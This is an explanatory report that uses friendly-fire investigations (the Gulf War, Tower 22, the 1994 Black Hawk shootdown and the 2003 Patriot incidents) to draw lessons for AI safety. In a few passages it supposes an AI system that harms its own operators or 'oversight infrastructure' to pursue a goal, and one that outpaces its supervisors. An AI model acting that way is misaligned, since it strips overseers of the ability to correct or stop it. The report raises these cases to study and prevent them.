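# What friendly-fire investigations teach about keeping AI systems from harming their own side

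## How forces tell friend from foe, and two ways a machine can harm its own side

Fratricide, or friendly fire, is an attack by a force on its own or allied people or equipment when it means to fight the enemy. In November 1758, for example, two British detachments, one of them under Colonel George Washington, converged on the same Pennsylvania hill in fog and failing light, mistook each other for French troops and opened fire. Between 13 and 40 men died. Washington's reports the next day left out how it had happened, and he first wrote about it almost thirty years later, in notes on a draft of his biography. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, tells the story partly to explain why the historical record is so poor, since commanders who have shot their own men seldom want to write it down.

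Since the 1980s, some of the weapons in these incidents have been highly automated. Armed forces have investigated several such cases at length, and their findings are among the few detailed accounts of automated systems harming the side that operated them. People who build AI systems can learn from these cases, but the findings mostly concern systems that mistook a friend for an enemy. They contain very little about a second kind of failure, in which a system identifies a friend correctly but harms it anyway because the friend stands in the way of its goal. A fix for one kind of failure may do nothing to prevent the other.

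### How often it happens

The number of friendly-fire casualties depends partly on the definition. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), its standing instruction on accidents, includes people "mistakenly or accidentally killed or wounded in action" by forces that are fighting an enemy or firing at what they believe is one. *Apache Helicopter Fratricide Incident*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, defines friendly fire more narrowly as the "intentional, but mistaken" use of weapons against friends. A shell that bursts early over friendly troops is friendly fire under the first definition but an accident under the second.

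The firmest official figures on friendly fire come from the 1991 Gulf War, where it killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent, and injured 72 of the 467 wounded. The Pentagon had at first counted only 11 deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans* reported that investigators reached the higher number by testing for the chemical traces that US munitions leave. Only US tanks fired depleted-uranium shells in that war, so a trace of uranium on a wrecked American vehicle showed that a US tank had hit it.

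Military writers long repeated that friendly fire caused 2 percent or less of casualties in earlier wars. Sa'adah, a doctor in the Army Surgeon General's office, called that nonsense in *Friendly Fire* (1992) because the figure came from a compilation of incident reports, which leaves out anything nobody reported. A casualty survey instead lists everyone killed or wounded in one defined fight and establishes whose weapon caused each wound. James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon, did this in 1943 and 1944 by keeping a diary of the casualties who reached the aid station and later interviewing survivors in rest camps. The table sets out the main surveys, using the Army's strict 1992 definition (the shooter must have meant to hit the enemy) for all the rows before the Gulf War.

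| Fight | Casualties studied | Share of deaths from friendly fire | Share of wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 15% | 11% |
| Bougainville, autopsies only | 91 | 24% | – |
| Vietnam, autopsies, 1967–68 | 500 | 10% | – |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 24% | 15% |

None of these figures is near 2 percent. But the surveys are few, and the Second World War ones cover jungle fighting by particular units, so they do not give a rate for a whole war. The Vietnam researchers were not studying friendly fire; later readers inferred it from wounds by four kinds of weapon that were almost certainly in American or allied hands. Sa'adah also regards the Gulf figures as minimums, since the Pentagon never stated that it had traced every wound. Some estimates are very loose, such as a wartime Canadian study, cited in the Dupuy Institute's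 *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025), that put Allied casualties from friendly artillery at between 7 and 21 percent. Close studies have usually attributed between a tenth and a quarter of deaths to friendly fire, but nobody knows the figure for the wars in between.

Analysts also disagree about what to divide friendly-fire deaths by. The 1991 share was high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. The Army's lessons-learned centre instead compared the 35 friendly-fire deaths with the 20,000 or more enemy dead, which gives a rate well under 1 percent and is closer to what an engineer would call an error rate. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks the comparison with enemy dead suits a war between equals, where relative losses help to decide who wins, but prefers the share of one's own casualties when the outcome is hardly in doubt.

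### From a blip to a shot

Combat identification is the process by which a force decides whether something it has detected is friendly, hostile or neutral. It starts with detection, which may be no more than a warm patch in a thermal sight or a blip on a radar. The crew then has to classify the object by working out whether it is a rock or a vehicle, whether it has wheels or tracks and, if it is a tank, who built it. The last step is to identify whose side it is on, and knowing who built it may not be enough. In 1991, for example, Syria was an ally but had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq.

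The next step is deciding whether to attack. A crew may identify a target as hostile and still hold fire because it is out of range or a nearer target is more dangerous. Rules of engagement, a force's standing instructions on when to shoot, also govern this decision, including what the crew should assume when the evidence is unclear. Once a person or a machine has fired, an operator can sometimes abort a guided missile in flight, but not a tank shell.

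In a near miss in the Gulf, one of these steps prevented a friendly-fire attack. A group of US tanks was waiting for a second unit, which had reported by radio that all its vehicles were still behind the tanks. Two Iraqi tanks crossed in front and the Americans destroyed them. Minutes later, two more armoured vehicles appeared, moving the same way. Everything about the situation suggested that they were Iraqi too. But one gunner noticed that their wheels looked hot in the thermal sight, as the wheels of American infantry carriers do, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles belonged to the second unit's scouts, who were lost and heading west although they had reported heading north.

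The scouts' navigation and the radio picture had both failed, and only the last check worked. Most incidents have several faults of this kind. When the Army sorted 58 cases of direct fire from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam by main cause, misidentification accounted for 26 percent and poor coordination for 45 percent. These percentages don't show how much fratricide each remedy could prevent, because fixing one fault can prevent an incident that had several. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a computer simulation of land combat in which fratricide disappeared when every crew knew where all its friends were, and also when every crew had perfect identification equipment.

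### Asking the target

IFF (identification friend or foe) sends a radio query to an aircraft or vehicle, whose transponder returns a coded reply. Britain and the United States developed it for aircraft in the Second World War. In the Mark XII, the standard US system in 1993, an antenna mounted with the radar sends pulses at 1.03 gigahertz toward one radar blip. The transponder replies at 1.09 gigahertz, and the reply appears on the operator's radar screen. In the secure mode, the query carries up to 32 encrypted pulses. The transponder ignores any query without valid encryption. Otherwise, an enemy could make every friendly aircraft in the area reveal itself.

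A valid answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly or civilian aircraft can be silent for many reasons. Its transponder may have failed or hold yesterday's code, or jamming may have drowned out the reply. The aircraft may belong to an airline or to an ally without the equipment. The pilot may also have switched the transponder off. Several pilots who flew over Vietnam told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did so as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that a reply to a stray query would give them away.

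This problem gets worse when a force has far more aircraft in the air than its enemy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 friendly aircraft and one enemy are in the air, and each friend answers 95 percent of the time. On average, five friends and the one enemy will stay silent, so a silent aircraft is five times as likely to be a friend as an enemy.

To confirm that a target is an enemy, a force needs other evidence, such as the sound of an engine, the frequency of a radar or the detailed shape of a radar echo. These methods don't need the target's cooperation, but they need a large library of signatures, including those of allies who may not want to share them. They are also less reliable when both sides use the same hardware. In 1991, French and Iraqi pilots flew some of the same French-built aircraft.

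### What happens if nobody acts

Highly automated weapons carry out most of this sequence themselves, and the firing mode determines what is left for a person to do. In semi-automatic mode the weapon fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes these modes for the Patriot air-defence missile, whose use in automatic mode preceded two fatal mistakes in 2003.

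If a Patriot operator is distracted or uncertain, the target passes without being fired on in semi-automatic mode, but the system launches a missile in automatic mode, even when the radar, computer and operator are the same. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, accepts the use of automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step, but objects to using it when a target's identity is ambiguous. He calls the engagement software "brittle", meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and in automatic mode the crew has few opportunities to influence it.

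### Two errors, one threshold

A force can mistakenly attack a friend or spare an enemy, and with a given quality of information it can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Let p be the probability that an unknown target is hostile, F the harm from hitting a friend, and E the harm from sparing an enemy. Shooting has the lower expected harm when p × E is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means p is greater than F / (F + E). The threshold is 10 percent if sparing an enemy would be nine times as harmful as hitting a friend, and 90 percent if the reverse is true.

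Navies and air forces have long reasoned roughly this way, whether or not they write it down. One attacker that gets through can cripple an aircraft carrier, so during hostilities the US Navy assumes that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show otherwise. Interceptor crews defending a wide area assume that an unknown aircraft might be a friend, because they have further layers of missiles and fighters behind them and a missed enemy does less harm. Tank crews are in a position more like the carrier's, because the tank that shoots first has a large advantage and the crew itself is at risk.

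People also move the threshold without meaning to. In air-defence exercises, gunners who had just come under attack were more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. Crews with the shortest-range guns, who must decide when a jet is already very close, made the most identification errors. Fear doesn't distort a machine's threshold, but someone still has to set it in advance, based on a guess about what the fight will be like.

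The Office of Technology Assessment sketches this trade-off as a curve. As precautions get stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, so total losses are lowest somewhere in the middle, though the sketch has no data to show where. The Gulf War illustrates the strict end. Patriot batteries were under standing orders not to fire at aircraft, and they shot down no friendly ones, although friendly pilots often strayed into their zones. They also contributed essentially nothing to the defence against aircraft. That mattered little because Iraq's air force was beaten so early, but it would matter against a stronger opponent.

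### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan near the Syrian border, and killed three soldiers. US officials blamed militias backed by Iran. The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024) reported the preliminary view of two unnamed officials in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*. The officials said that an American drone had been returning at the same time, and that the defenders may have confused the two and so not tried to shoot the attacker down. If they were right, the attack is a clear example of the harm a force can suffer by sparing an enemy.

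The story soon changed when an initial military assessment, described in a Washington Post report reposted by UAS Vision, found that the base had probably not detected the drone, perhaps because it flew so low. The assessment also found that Tower 22 had no weapon that could shoot down a drone, only electronic systems to disable drones or throw them off course.

The Army's full investigation, which Stars and Stripes (2025) described in detail, does not fully match either version. At 5:30 in the morning the watch crew was following the American drone as it came in to land, and had the base's surveillance camera on it too. A minute later an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south. Nobody assessed it or told the base to take cover. It exploded four minutes later. The crew told investigators they had not seen a drone, only two objects they took for birds or thought too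 far away to worry about. The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft".

So the friendly drone probably contributed by distracting the crew. The published findings do not show that anyone judged the attacker to be American. Identification stopped after the first step, and an unidentified object was treated the same way as a friendly one. Even without a weapon, the crew could have given a warning. Some of the blame also belongs higher up, and the investigation is not quite consistent about this. It faults the outpost's leaders for failing to "visualize risk", yet four months earlier the regional Army headquarters had turned down a request for a system to shoot down drones.

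### Harming a friend who has been recognised

In all these cases, the shooter or the weapon misidentifies the target. On 2 February 1991 an American missile built to home on enemy radars failed to acquire its Iraqi target, locked onto a US radar and wounded two soldiers. Better information about who owned the radar could have prevented the accident.

The Pentagon's list of friendly-fire incidents in that war includes one deliberate act. On 27 February, US tanks destroyed three damaged American tanks so that the enemy could not use them. The gunners knew the tanks were American, so no identification system would have stopped them, and their commanders would not have wanted it to. The corresponding human crime is "fragging", the deliberate killing of a comrade. We Are The Mighty notes that the US military treats fragging as murder and keeps it separate from friendly fire.

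Some cases fall between these two. An infantry officer who served in Vietnam described accepting up to 5 percent casualties from his own side's artillery during an assault. The reasoning was that losing 5 percent to friendly shells and 5 percent to the enemy was better than losing the 15 percent that an unsuppressed enemy would inflict. He did not see his own soldiers as obstacles, but he knew that the shells would hit some of them and had decided how many casualties to accept. An AI system would learn how to weigh such losses from its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training and so shapes what it pursues. If the rule gives too little weight to losses on the system's own side, the system could make trades that no officer would accept, even if it labelled every target correctly.

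Obstruction goes further, because harming the friend helps the machine achieve its goal. The most likely victims are the people who can order it to stop. This report uses "oversight infrastructure" to mean the people, communication links, monitors and stop controls through which a system is supervised. The best-known picture of a machine attacking its oversight infrastructure is the imagined drone that attacks its own operator. Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting them. An IFF set does not provide corrigibility, and with perfect identification, a drone like the one imagined above could even locate its operator precisely.

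People can come to ignore calls to cease fire without any malice. In January 1945, German tanks near the town of Osheim waited for an American barrage to begin and then shelled the leading American battalion, which reported that its own artillery was hitting it. The gunners stopped, as the Germans had intended. The US 3rd Infantry Division later adopted a rule that gunners should finish planned barrages whatever the forward units reported, and the Office of Technology Assessment thinks the rule may have contributed to later fratricides. The division had reason to distrust such reports, but under the rule its gunners would keep firing even when they were hitting their own troops and those troops asked them to stop.

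### Who investigates, and for whom

The US military normally runs two investigations into a friendly-fire incident, under the same Department of Defense instruction that defines the term. The combatant commander, who is in charge of US forces in the region, must convene a legal investigation to gather evidence for lawsuits, claims, disciplinary action and public disclosure. A separate safety investigation, usually run by the service that suffered the greater loss, is meant only to prevent a recurrence. Nobody who works on the safety investigation may conduct the legal one.

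Safety and legal investigations are separate because their purposes conflict. A gunner who expects punishment has good reason to say little, so safety investigators may promise a witness confidentiality. The promise covers only what the witness tells them, and the same statement is not protected if the witness repeats it to legal investigators. If the safety team finds that a crime helped cause the incident, it must suspend its work, preserve the evidence and alert criminal investigators.

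To protect candour, the safety team's analysis, its view of the causes and its recommendations are all privileged, and the military can withhold them from the public. Families and researchers therefore depend mostly on the legal file, which investigators compiled with liability and discipline in mind. Even that file may be released only in part. The Army withheld over half of the Tower 22 report, which ran to more than 4,500 pages.

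The legal inquiry has its own weakness because the force is judging its own officers. Early on 27 February 1991, American soldiers mistook Corporal Douglas Fielder and his fellow engineers for Iraqis and killed Fielder. An Army investigation cleared the officers involved. Two senators asked for an outside review, and GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) found serious flaws in the Army's investigation. The investigators had never tried to resolve conflicting claims about warning shots and return fire. A military lawyer who reviewed the Army's work believed that one investigating officer had reached his conclusion in advance, and recommended reprimands. The Army withdrew some of the reprimands and never put the others on file.

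## The two Black Hawk helicopters shot down over Iraq in 1994

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather over northern Iraq, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Fifteen of the dead were Americans, and the rest included British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. Congress's auditors, the GAO, had already found serious flaws in the Army's inquiry into Corporal Fielder's death. They interviewed more than 160 people for their review of the Black Hawk case, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

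People chose the targets and fired the missiles. But they relied on a large system of radars, transponders, shared displays and controllers to tell friend from foe, and almost all of the equipment worked.

### From the border to the missiles

After the Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from the airspace north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds. Each day, fighters were supposed to sweep this no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else entered. Controllers directed traffic from an AWACS, a large radar aircraft that circled over Turkey. The Army's Black Hawks carried officials and supplies to Kurdish towns.

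The two helicopters crossed into the zone at 9:21, about an hour before the fighters. Commanders had exempted the Black Hawks from waiting for the sweep because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the border. Leveson, Allen and Storey note in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exemption. The helicopter crews also kept two settings that they should have changed at the border. In Mode I, one of several modes on their IFF equipment, they stayed on code 42, which was correct over Turkey that day, instead of switching to 52 for the zone. They also stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft on their way to the zone, so they could not hear the fighters, which used a different one.

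The AWACS crew knew about the helicopters, at least at first. A controller marked them on the radar display with an H and marked them again when they left Zakhu at 9:54. The pilots gave their destination as "Lima", the code name for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. The controller didn't know what the code name meant and didn't look it up. He assumed the helicopters would stay near the border, as they usually did.

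At 10:12 the helicopters entered mountainous terrain and the radar lost them. The computer kept moving their track (its record of a detected object) at the last known speed and heading, but without the H. A surveillance officer noticed and put a flashing arrow on the screen of the senior director, who supervised the controllers. He didn't respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. The crew then removed the symbol, assuming the helicopters had landed. The senior director later explained that commanders on the ground saw the same display in real time, and the crew hadn't wanted to send them an inaccurate picture.

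The F-15s entered the zone at 10:20. Two minutes later, the lead pilot's radar detected a low, slow target about 40 miles away. He reported it, and a controller answered that his own display showed nothing there. The pilot queried the target in IFF Mode I and got no friendly reply. He then tried Mode IV, the encrypted mode, which showed a friend for about a second and then nothing for the next four or five. When he reported the contact again at 20 miles, the controller had a radar return there but did not mention that it might be a friend. By then the AWACS was receiving IFF replies from the helicopters, intermittently at first and then continuously for two minutes.

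The rules required the pilots to identify aircraft by sight before shooting. The lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots, several hundred feet above the helicopters and well to one side, and saw them for three or four seconds. He took them for Hinds, the Soviet-built gunships that Iraq flew, and checked the shape against a book of silhouettes. The wingman saw them for two or three seconds. When the lead pilot asked him to confirm the identification, he called "Tally two", which the lead pilot understood as agreement. The wingman later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot told the AWACS crew that the fighters were engaging, made one last Mode I check, and at 10:30 fired at the rear helicopter. The wingman destroyed the other. The encounter lasted about eight minutes.

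According to the Air Commando Association, the commander of the unit responsible for search and rescue was alarmed to hear that F-15s had shot down two Hinds. He knew that no Hind had operated in northern Iraq for two years and that two Black Hawks were out flying, and this ordinary background knowledge gave him reason to doubt the identification as soon as he heard it.

### Why the electronic check failed

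The president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that the F-15s got no Mode I reply because the helicopters were using the wrong code. GAO found this to be an error. On some of the attempts that the lead pilot described, his equipment was set to show any reply in Mode I or Mode II, whatever the code. He should have seen one. (Leveson and colleagues report this finding as being about Mode IV, which is a slip.)

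Nobody has explained the missing replies. Tests on the lead F-15 a few days later found no fault. The wingman's set could not display Mode IV signals from the test equipment, although a laboratory that took it apart found nothing wrong. The shootdown destroyed one helicopter's transponder. The other had been switched on, but investigators could not establish whether it was fully working. The lead pilot's account also changed. On the day of the shootdown he reported a positive Mode IV reply, but nine days later he described it as a one-second anomaly.

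The fighter pilots could also have checked Mode II, which was a better means of identification than Mode I. Mode I had only 32 possible codes, while Mode II had 4,096 and identified a particular aircraft. The written orders named Modes II and IV as the primary means of identification in the zone, and the Black Hawks were sending the correct Mode II codes. But in his briefing before take-off, the lead pilot had specified Modes I and IV.

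### The inquiries and the punishments

A confidential safety investigation began on the day of the shootdown, but within hours the Secretary of Defense replaced it with a public accident investigation. Leveson and colleagues discount much of the pilots' testimony because the pilots faced possible charges. A cockpit recording could have been used to check the testimony, but the lead pilot had forgotten to switch on the recorder.

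The board took testimony from 137 witnesses and reported in 42 days. It described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters and ended with the lead pilot's misidentification and the wingman's failure to correct him. GAO accepted that chain but found two omissions besides the mistake about IFF. Both concerned the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS who represented the commanders on the ground. The board's report left out the pilots' duty to report any unidentified aircraft to this officer. It also cited testimony that he had no authority over such encounters, although better-placed witnesses had told the board that he could stop one.

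He knew about the intercept and said nothing. He testified that he was working out whether the helicopters might be bait for an Iraqi trap, and that he had no idea the pilots would act so quickly. GAO would not predict whether a direct call to him would have changed the outcome.

The military investigated 14 officers. A court-martial tried only one, the senior director, for dereliction of duty and acquitted him. Ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. The wingman had also faced a charge of negligent homicide, but the investigating officer recommended dismissal because he thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, which would have relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. Another officer advised against homicide charges for the AWACS crew because they could not have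 foreseen the pilots' mistake.

In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing on the case, the Air Force's chief of staff found that several officers' performance evaluations did not mention their failures. He wrote critical letters for seven of them. He also barred both pilots from flying for three years, and three AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

### Undisciplined pilots, drifting practice or missing control

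The Air Force's own task force attributed the shootdown to two failures by individual crews and concluded that the incident did not point to a larger problem. It found that the AWACS crew had not given the pilots an accurate picture and that the pilots had misidentified the target. Owskey (1996), an Air Force officer at the Army War College, blamed "undisciplined aggressiveness" in the subtitle of the paper *Fratricide*.

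There is good evidence for that view. The helicopters were flying away from the protected Kurdish area and threatened nobody. The mission director told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkey, refuelled and come back before such slow aircraft left the zone. Because waiting risked so little, the pilots should have been nearly certain before firing. The wingman told GAO that they should have taken another pass. The task force commander suspected that the pilots hurried because two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later. F-16 pilots had scored the operation's only earlier fighter kill, and the rivalry with them had become intense.

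About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had ignored repeated orders from the Airborne Command Element to break off an intercept. They obeyed only when he ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base. That evening several pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player", and officials said the F-15 community felt he had interfered with its job. This is the closest the case comes to the other kind of failure in this report, in which a system treats its supervisors as obstacles, because the pilots had come to see a control on their actions as an intrusion. They never meant to harm him, though, and the pilots who shot down the helicopters on 14 April sincerely believed they were attacking Iraqis.

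The pilots' certainty had causes beyond individual error. The day's orders listed the Black Hawks' flying times only "as required", and the pilots believed that no friendly helicopters were in the zone. The photographs of Black Hawks that the Army had supplied for their training were taken from the ground, and none showed the wing-mounted fuel tanks that made these two look like Hinds. Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, quotes the Secretary of the Air Force writing in 1993 that such missions needed no special training and that "pre-mission briefings are sufficient".

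Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) offers a different account. Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, called the central mechanism practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". A unit finds a way of working that suits its tasks better than the rulebook does. When nothing goes wrong, the shortcut becomes normal, and new members learn it as standard practice. This becomes dangerous when units that have drifted separately have to rely on each other. In his account, people behaved about as anyone would have expected, and he called the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization".

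The AWACS crews' handling of helicopters shows how this can happen. One controller was responsible for aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand them to a second controller at the border. Helicopters usually flew only a few miles in and soon came out again, so two handovers probably seemed a waste of effort, and the first controller kept them. This was safe enough while the helicopters stayed near the border, but on the day of the shootdown they flew deep into the zone, and the controller responsible for it wasn't following them.

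Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a problem of control. Every level of an organisation, from the joint chiefs down to the pilot, has to keep the level below it within limits, such as never firing on a friendly aircraft. To do this, a controller needs an accurate picture of what it controls, some means of acting on it, and feedback about the result. An accident happens when one of these is missing or wrong, or when two controllers each think the other is responsible.

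Their best example is the task force commander. He often rode in the Black Hawks and had the impression that the AWACS was following them well. He also flew F-16s and had seen the helicopters' schedules at that squadron's briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received them. The head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low. F-15s never flew low, and nobody had obtained the schedules for their pilots, but the commander's feedback came only from the Black Hawks and the F-16 squadron, where things looked fine.

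The F-15s had new anti-jamming radios that could communicate with the Black Hawks' older ones only if the fighter pilots switched to a plain mode. For that reason, the helicopters were kept on their original frequency as a safety measure. But the orders on when F-15 pilots should use plain mode listed other aircraft and omitted Black Hawks. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them. They asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots, but got new radios only after the shootdown killed 26 people.

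The two accounts overlap more than their disagreements suggest. Snook traced the missed handover to a broken computer terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat together. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side. But their own explanation, that a shortcut became routine, is essentially practical drift. They also ask who should have been watching for it. Leveson objects more broadly to the theory Snook drew on. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that research on organisations with few accidents has limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

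Choosing between such accounts is hard because each selects from the same huge file. An official at the Air Force command that ran one of the inquiries counted more than 130 mistakes. *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort* (Ladkin and Stuphorn, 2004) presents its own causal analysis, based on the board's summary, and compares it with Snook's. *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems* (Blane, Rafferty and Stanton, 2012) uses the case to compare several methods of accident analysis.

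### The code that nobody corrected

The Black Hawks were using code 42 inside the zone, which other helicopter pilots told GAO they did routinely and had never been told was wrong. Time's *So, Who's to Blame?* quotes an Army captain who had flown over Iraq for nine months as saying, "They were flying on the only code they were given," though the article seems to confuse the code with the radio frequency. Army pilots in the article said they made no change until five days after the shootdown.

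Individual error is a poor explanation here. One crew might forget to change a code, but when every crew uses the same wrong one, the cause must be something they share. The AWACS controllers could be blamed for not correcting the crews, but so could every controller who had worked with the helicopters before.

Practical drift explains how the mistake lasted. The AWACS could track the helicopters with either code, and the Black Hawks rarely met a fighter for which the code mattered, so using the wrong one caused no problems. But drift means moving away from a procedure that people once followed. If the Army pilots are right that they never received the second code, the Air Force's procedure for all aircraft did not reach them, and they had nothing to drift from. Drift may still describe the controllers if they once corrected such errors and later stopped, but neither GAO nor Leveson and colleagues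 establish that they ever corrected them.

The systems model fits best because it directs attention to the missing connection between the Army's helicopters and the Air Force's planes. They had separate chains of command, which met only at the task force commander. After September 1991, the task force had abolished the post that linked the two headquarters and did not replace it. The helicopter unit had sent nobody to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. No one had the job of comparing the codes that the two groups actually used.

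The model is hard to prove wrong, because after any accident an analyst can find a check that would have prevented it. It does not rank the 130 mistakes, and it does little to explain why these two pilots did not make a second pass. The code mismatch may not have been decisive, since the F-15s should have received some reply on other attempts, so it is stronger evidence about how the organisation worked than about why the missiles were fired.

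### A machine in the fighter's place

Several people broke rules that morning. But a machine that followed every rule could have made the same mistaken identification if it had only the information the F-15 pilots had. The facts that could have saved the helicopters were spread among people who had no routine way to combine them.

| Who | What they knew | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk crews | Their route, and their exemption from waiting for the sweep | The Mode I code for the zone |
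| AWACS controller for aircraft en route | That two Black Hawks had left Zakhu | Where "Lima" was, and so how far they would go |
| F-15 pilots | The position and speed of two unknown helicopters | The helicopters' schedule, and news of the exemption |
| F-16 squadron | The helicopters' schedule | Any sight of the encounter |
| Task force commander | That F-16 pilots had the schedule | That F-15 pilots did not |

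Suppose, with invented numbers, that a friendly helicopter fails to answer an IFF query one time in five and an enemy never answers. After a silence, a system that assumes half the helicopters it meets are friendly would calculate a one in six chance that this one is friendly. A system that assumes only one in a hundred are friendly would put the chance at about one in 500. Both systems have the same radar and transponder data, and their estimates differ because only the first has the schedule of friendly flights. An AI system built on the F-15 squadron's data would also lack that schedule, and one trained on the squadron's photographs would have no examples of a Black Hawk with wing tanks viewed from above.

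Pooling everyone's data would help, but only if the shared data shows what is uncertain. The AWACS crew removed the helicopters' symbol for the sake of accuracy, because they no longer knew where the helicopters were, but this made the sky look empty to anyone who checked the display afterwards. Software could instead keep a friendly aircraft on the display after losing track of it and draw a growing circle around its last known position. It could then require a further check before any weapon system classifies an unknown aircraft inside that circle as hostile.

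The orders were written to slow an encounter down so that commanders could look into it. According to Leveson and colleagues, the lead pilot should have waited for the Airborne Command Element to approve the shot. The procedure was semi-automatic on paper but ran in automatic mode, because that officer's silence was enough to let the attack go ahead. The two pilots took eight minutes to outpace their supervisors, and a machine could do it in seconds.

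### What changed afterwards

The first reforms came within a day. Commanders tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters and put the Black Hawks' flight times on the daily orders. They also gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, painted white stripes on their rotor blades, and required a spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode IV was working before it entered the zone. An F-15 pilot joined the task force's staff, after the Air Force refused several earlier requests for one. One official told GAO that this "paid big dividends".

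The Air Force retrained and recertified every AWACS crew by October 1994 and increased the number of crews from 28 to 40 by August 1996. The crews' time away from home fell from 166 to 135 days a year, still above the recommended 120. In January 1996, fighter units received new recognition software with images of aircraft from many angles.

Most of the evidence for these measures shows only that the Air Force carried them out. GAO did not assess whether they were the right ones. Some clearly close a gap, since a pilot with the flight times and a working radio can find out who is below. The effect of retraining is harder to judge. In October 1995, a year and a half after the shootdown, a second team inspected the operation and made 166 further recommendations, about four times as many as the first team had.

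The accident record can't show whether safety has improved either. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident before the shootdown. If the underlying risk was about one such accident in 50,000 hours and nothing had improved, there would still be a 37 percent chance of flying the next 50,000 hours without another. That chance would fall to 5 percent over roughly 150,000 hours. The spoken Mode IV check shows only that a transponder works at the border, and nobody knows why the Black Hawks' replies reached the AWACS but not the fighters.

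## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* pointed out, so almost any aircraft a Patriot crew could hit was friendly. Unlike the 1994 Black Hawk shootdowns, in which pilots misidentified the helicopters by eye, the Patriot shootdowns began with a computer's misidentification, which its operators had little time or training to question.

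A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers watch the air picture. The computer classifies each object the radar tracks by its flight path and other features, and may label it an aircraft, a ballistic missile such as a Scud, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. The labels mattered because the batteries had different orders for each type of object. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, the Patriots were there to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. In both fatal shootdowns, the screen showed the aircraft as a missile.

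### A descending bomber labelled as a missile

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March. The pilot had just begun to descend. A symbol on a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply, so they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

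The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The board listed eight contributory factors, including the Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile. The definition was very broad because it covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met it as the aircraft began its descent. The board thought the definition should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

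The lack of an IFF reply also contributed to the label. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew could follow the procedure for aircraft with a dead transponder only if they knew about the fault. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a factor, although a transponder without power might not have responded in Mode 1 either.

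The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a wider view of the air traffic.

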